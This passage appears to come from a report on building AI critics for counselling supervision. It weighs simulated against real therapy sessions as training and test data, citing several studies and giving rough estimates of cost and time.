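The best argument for simulation is that it can produce rare events on demand. Suppose a client hints at suicidal thoughts in one session out of 50, and trainees handle the hint badly a fifth of the time. A developer would need about 25,000 real sessions to collect 100 such mistakes. With actors who always give the hint, 500 sessions would be enough if trainees made the mistake equally often. A simulated counsellor could produce 100 mistakes in an afternoon, but they might all be variations of the same one.

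### Models trained on simulated and real sessions

Only a few studies have directly compared simulated and real training data, and they trained models to counsel rather than to criticise. *MentalChat16K* (2025) fine-tuned seven models on simulated conversations, real interviews or both. The GPT-4 judge consistently favoured the models trained on simulated data, and human judges often did too. Ratings from another AI judge, Gemini Pro, showed benefits from the real interviews in tasks that required understanding real situations. Training on both kinds of data didn't consistently help.

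*Hybrid Training Approaches for LLMs* (2024) found that a model trained on both real and simulated sessions scored higher for empathy and relevance than one trained only on real sessions. The test was small, and the combined training data also covered a wider range of situations, so simulation itself may not explain the advantage.

Even data described as real may contain text written by a model. *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025) compared models trained on simulated therapy with one trained on Psych8k, a collection of real interactions that GPT-4 had rewritten. Rewriting can remove the hesitations and awkward replies a supervisor would comment on.

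These results are a weak reason to prefer simulated data. Judges who rate a reply for empathy or listening may reward the polished style that models learn from simulated conversations, and their ratings don't measure whether the model adapts to a client over a whole session. For oversight, it would be more useful to train one critic on simulated sessions and another on the same number of real ones, then test both on other real sessions.

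Whatever a developer uses for training, the test set should contain real practice, so that the developer can find out whether a critic trained on thousands of invented mistakes can recognise a real one. Two reviewers could judge 500 acts from real therapy sessions in about 133 hours, which would cost only $4,000 to $20,000 under the same assumptions as before.
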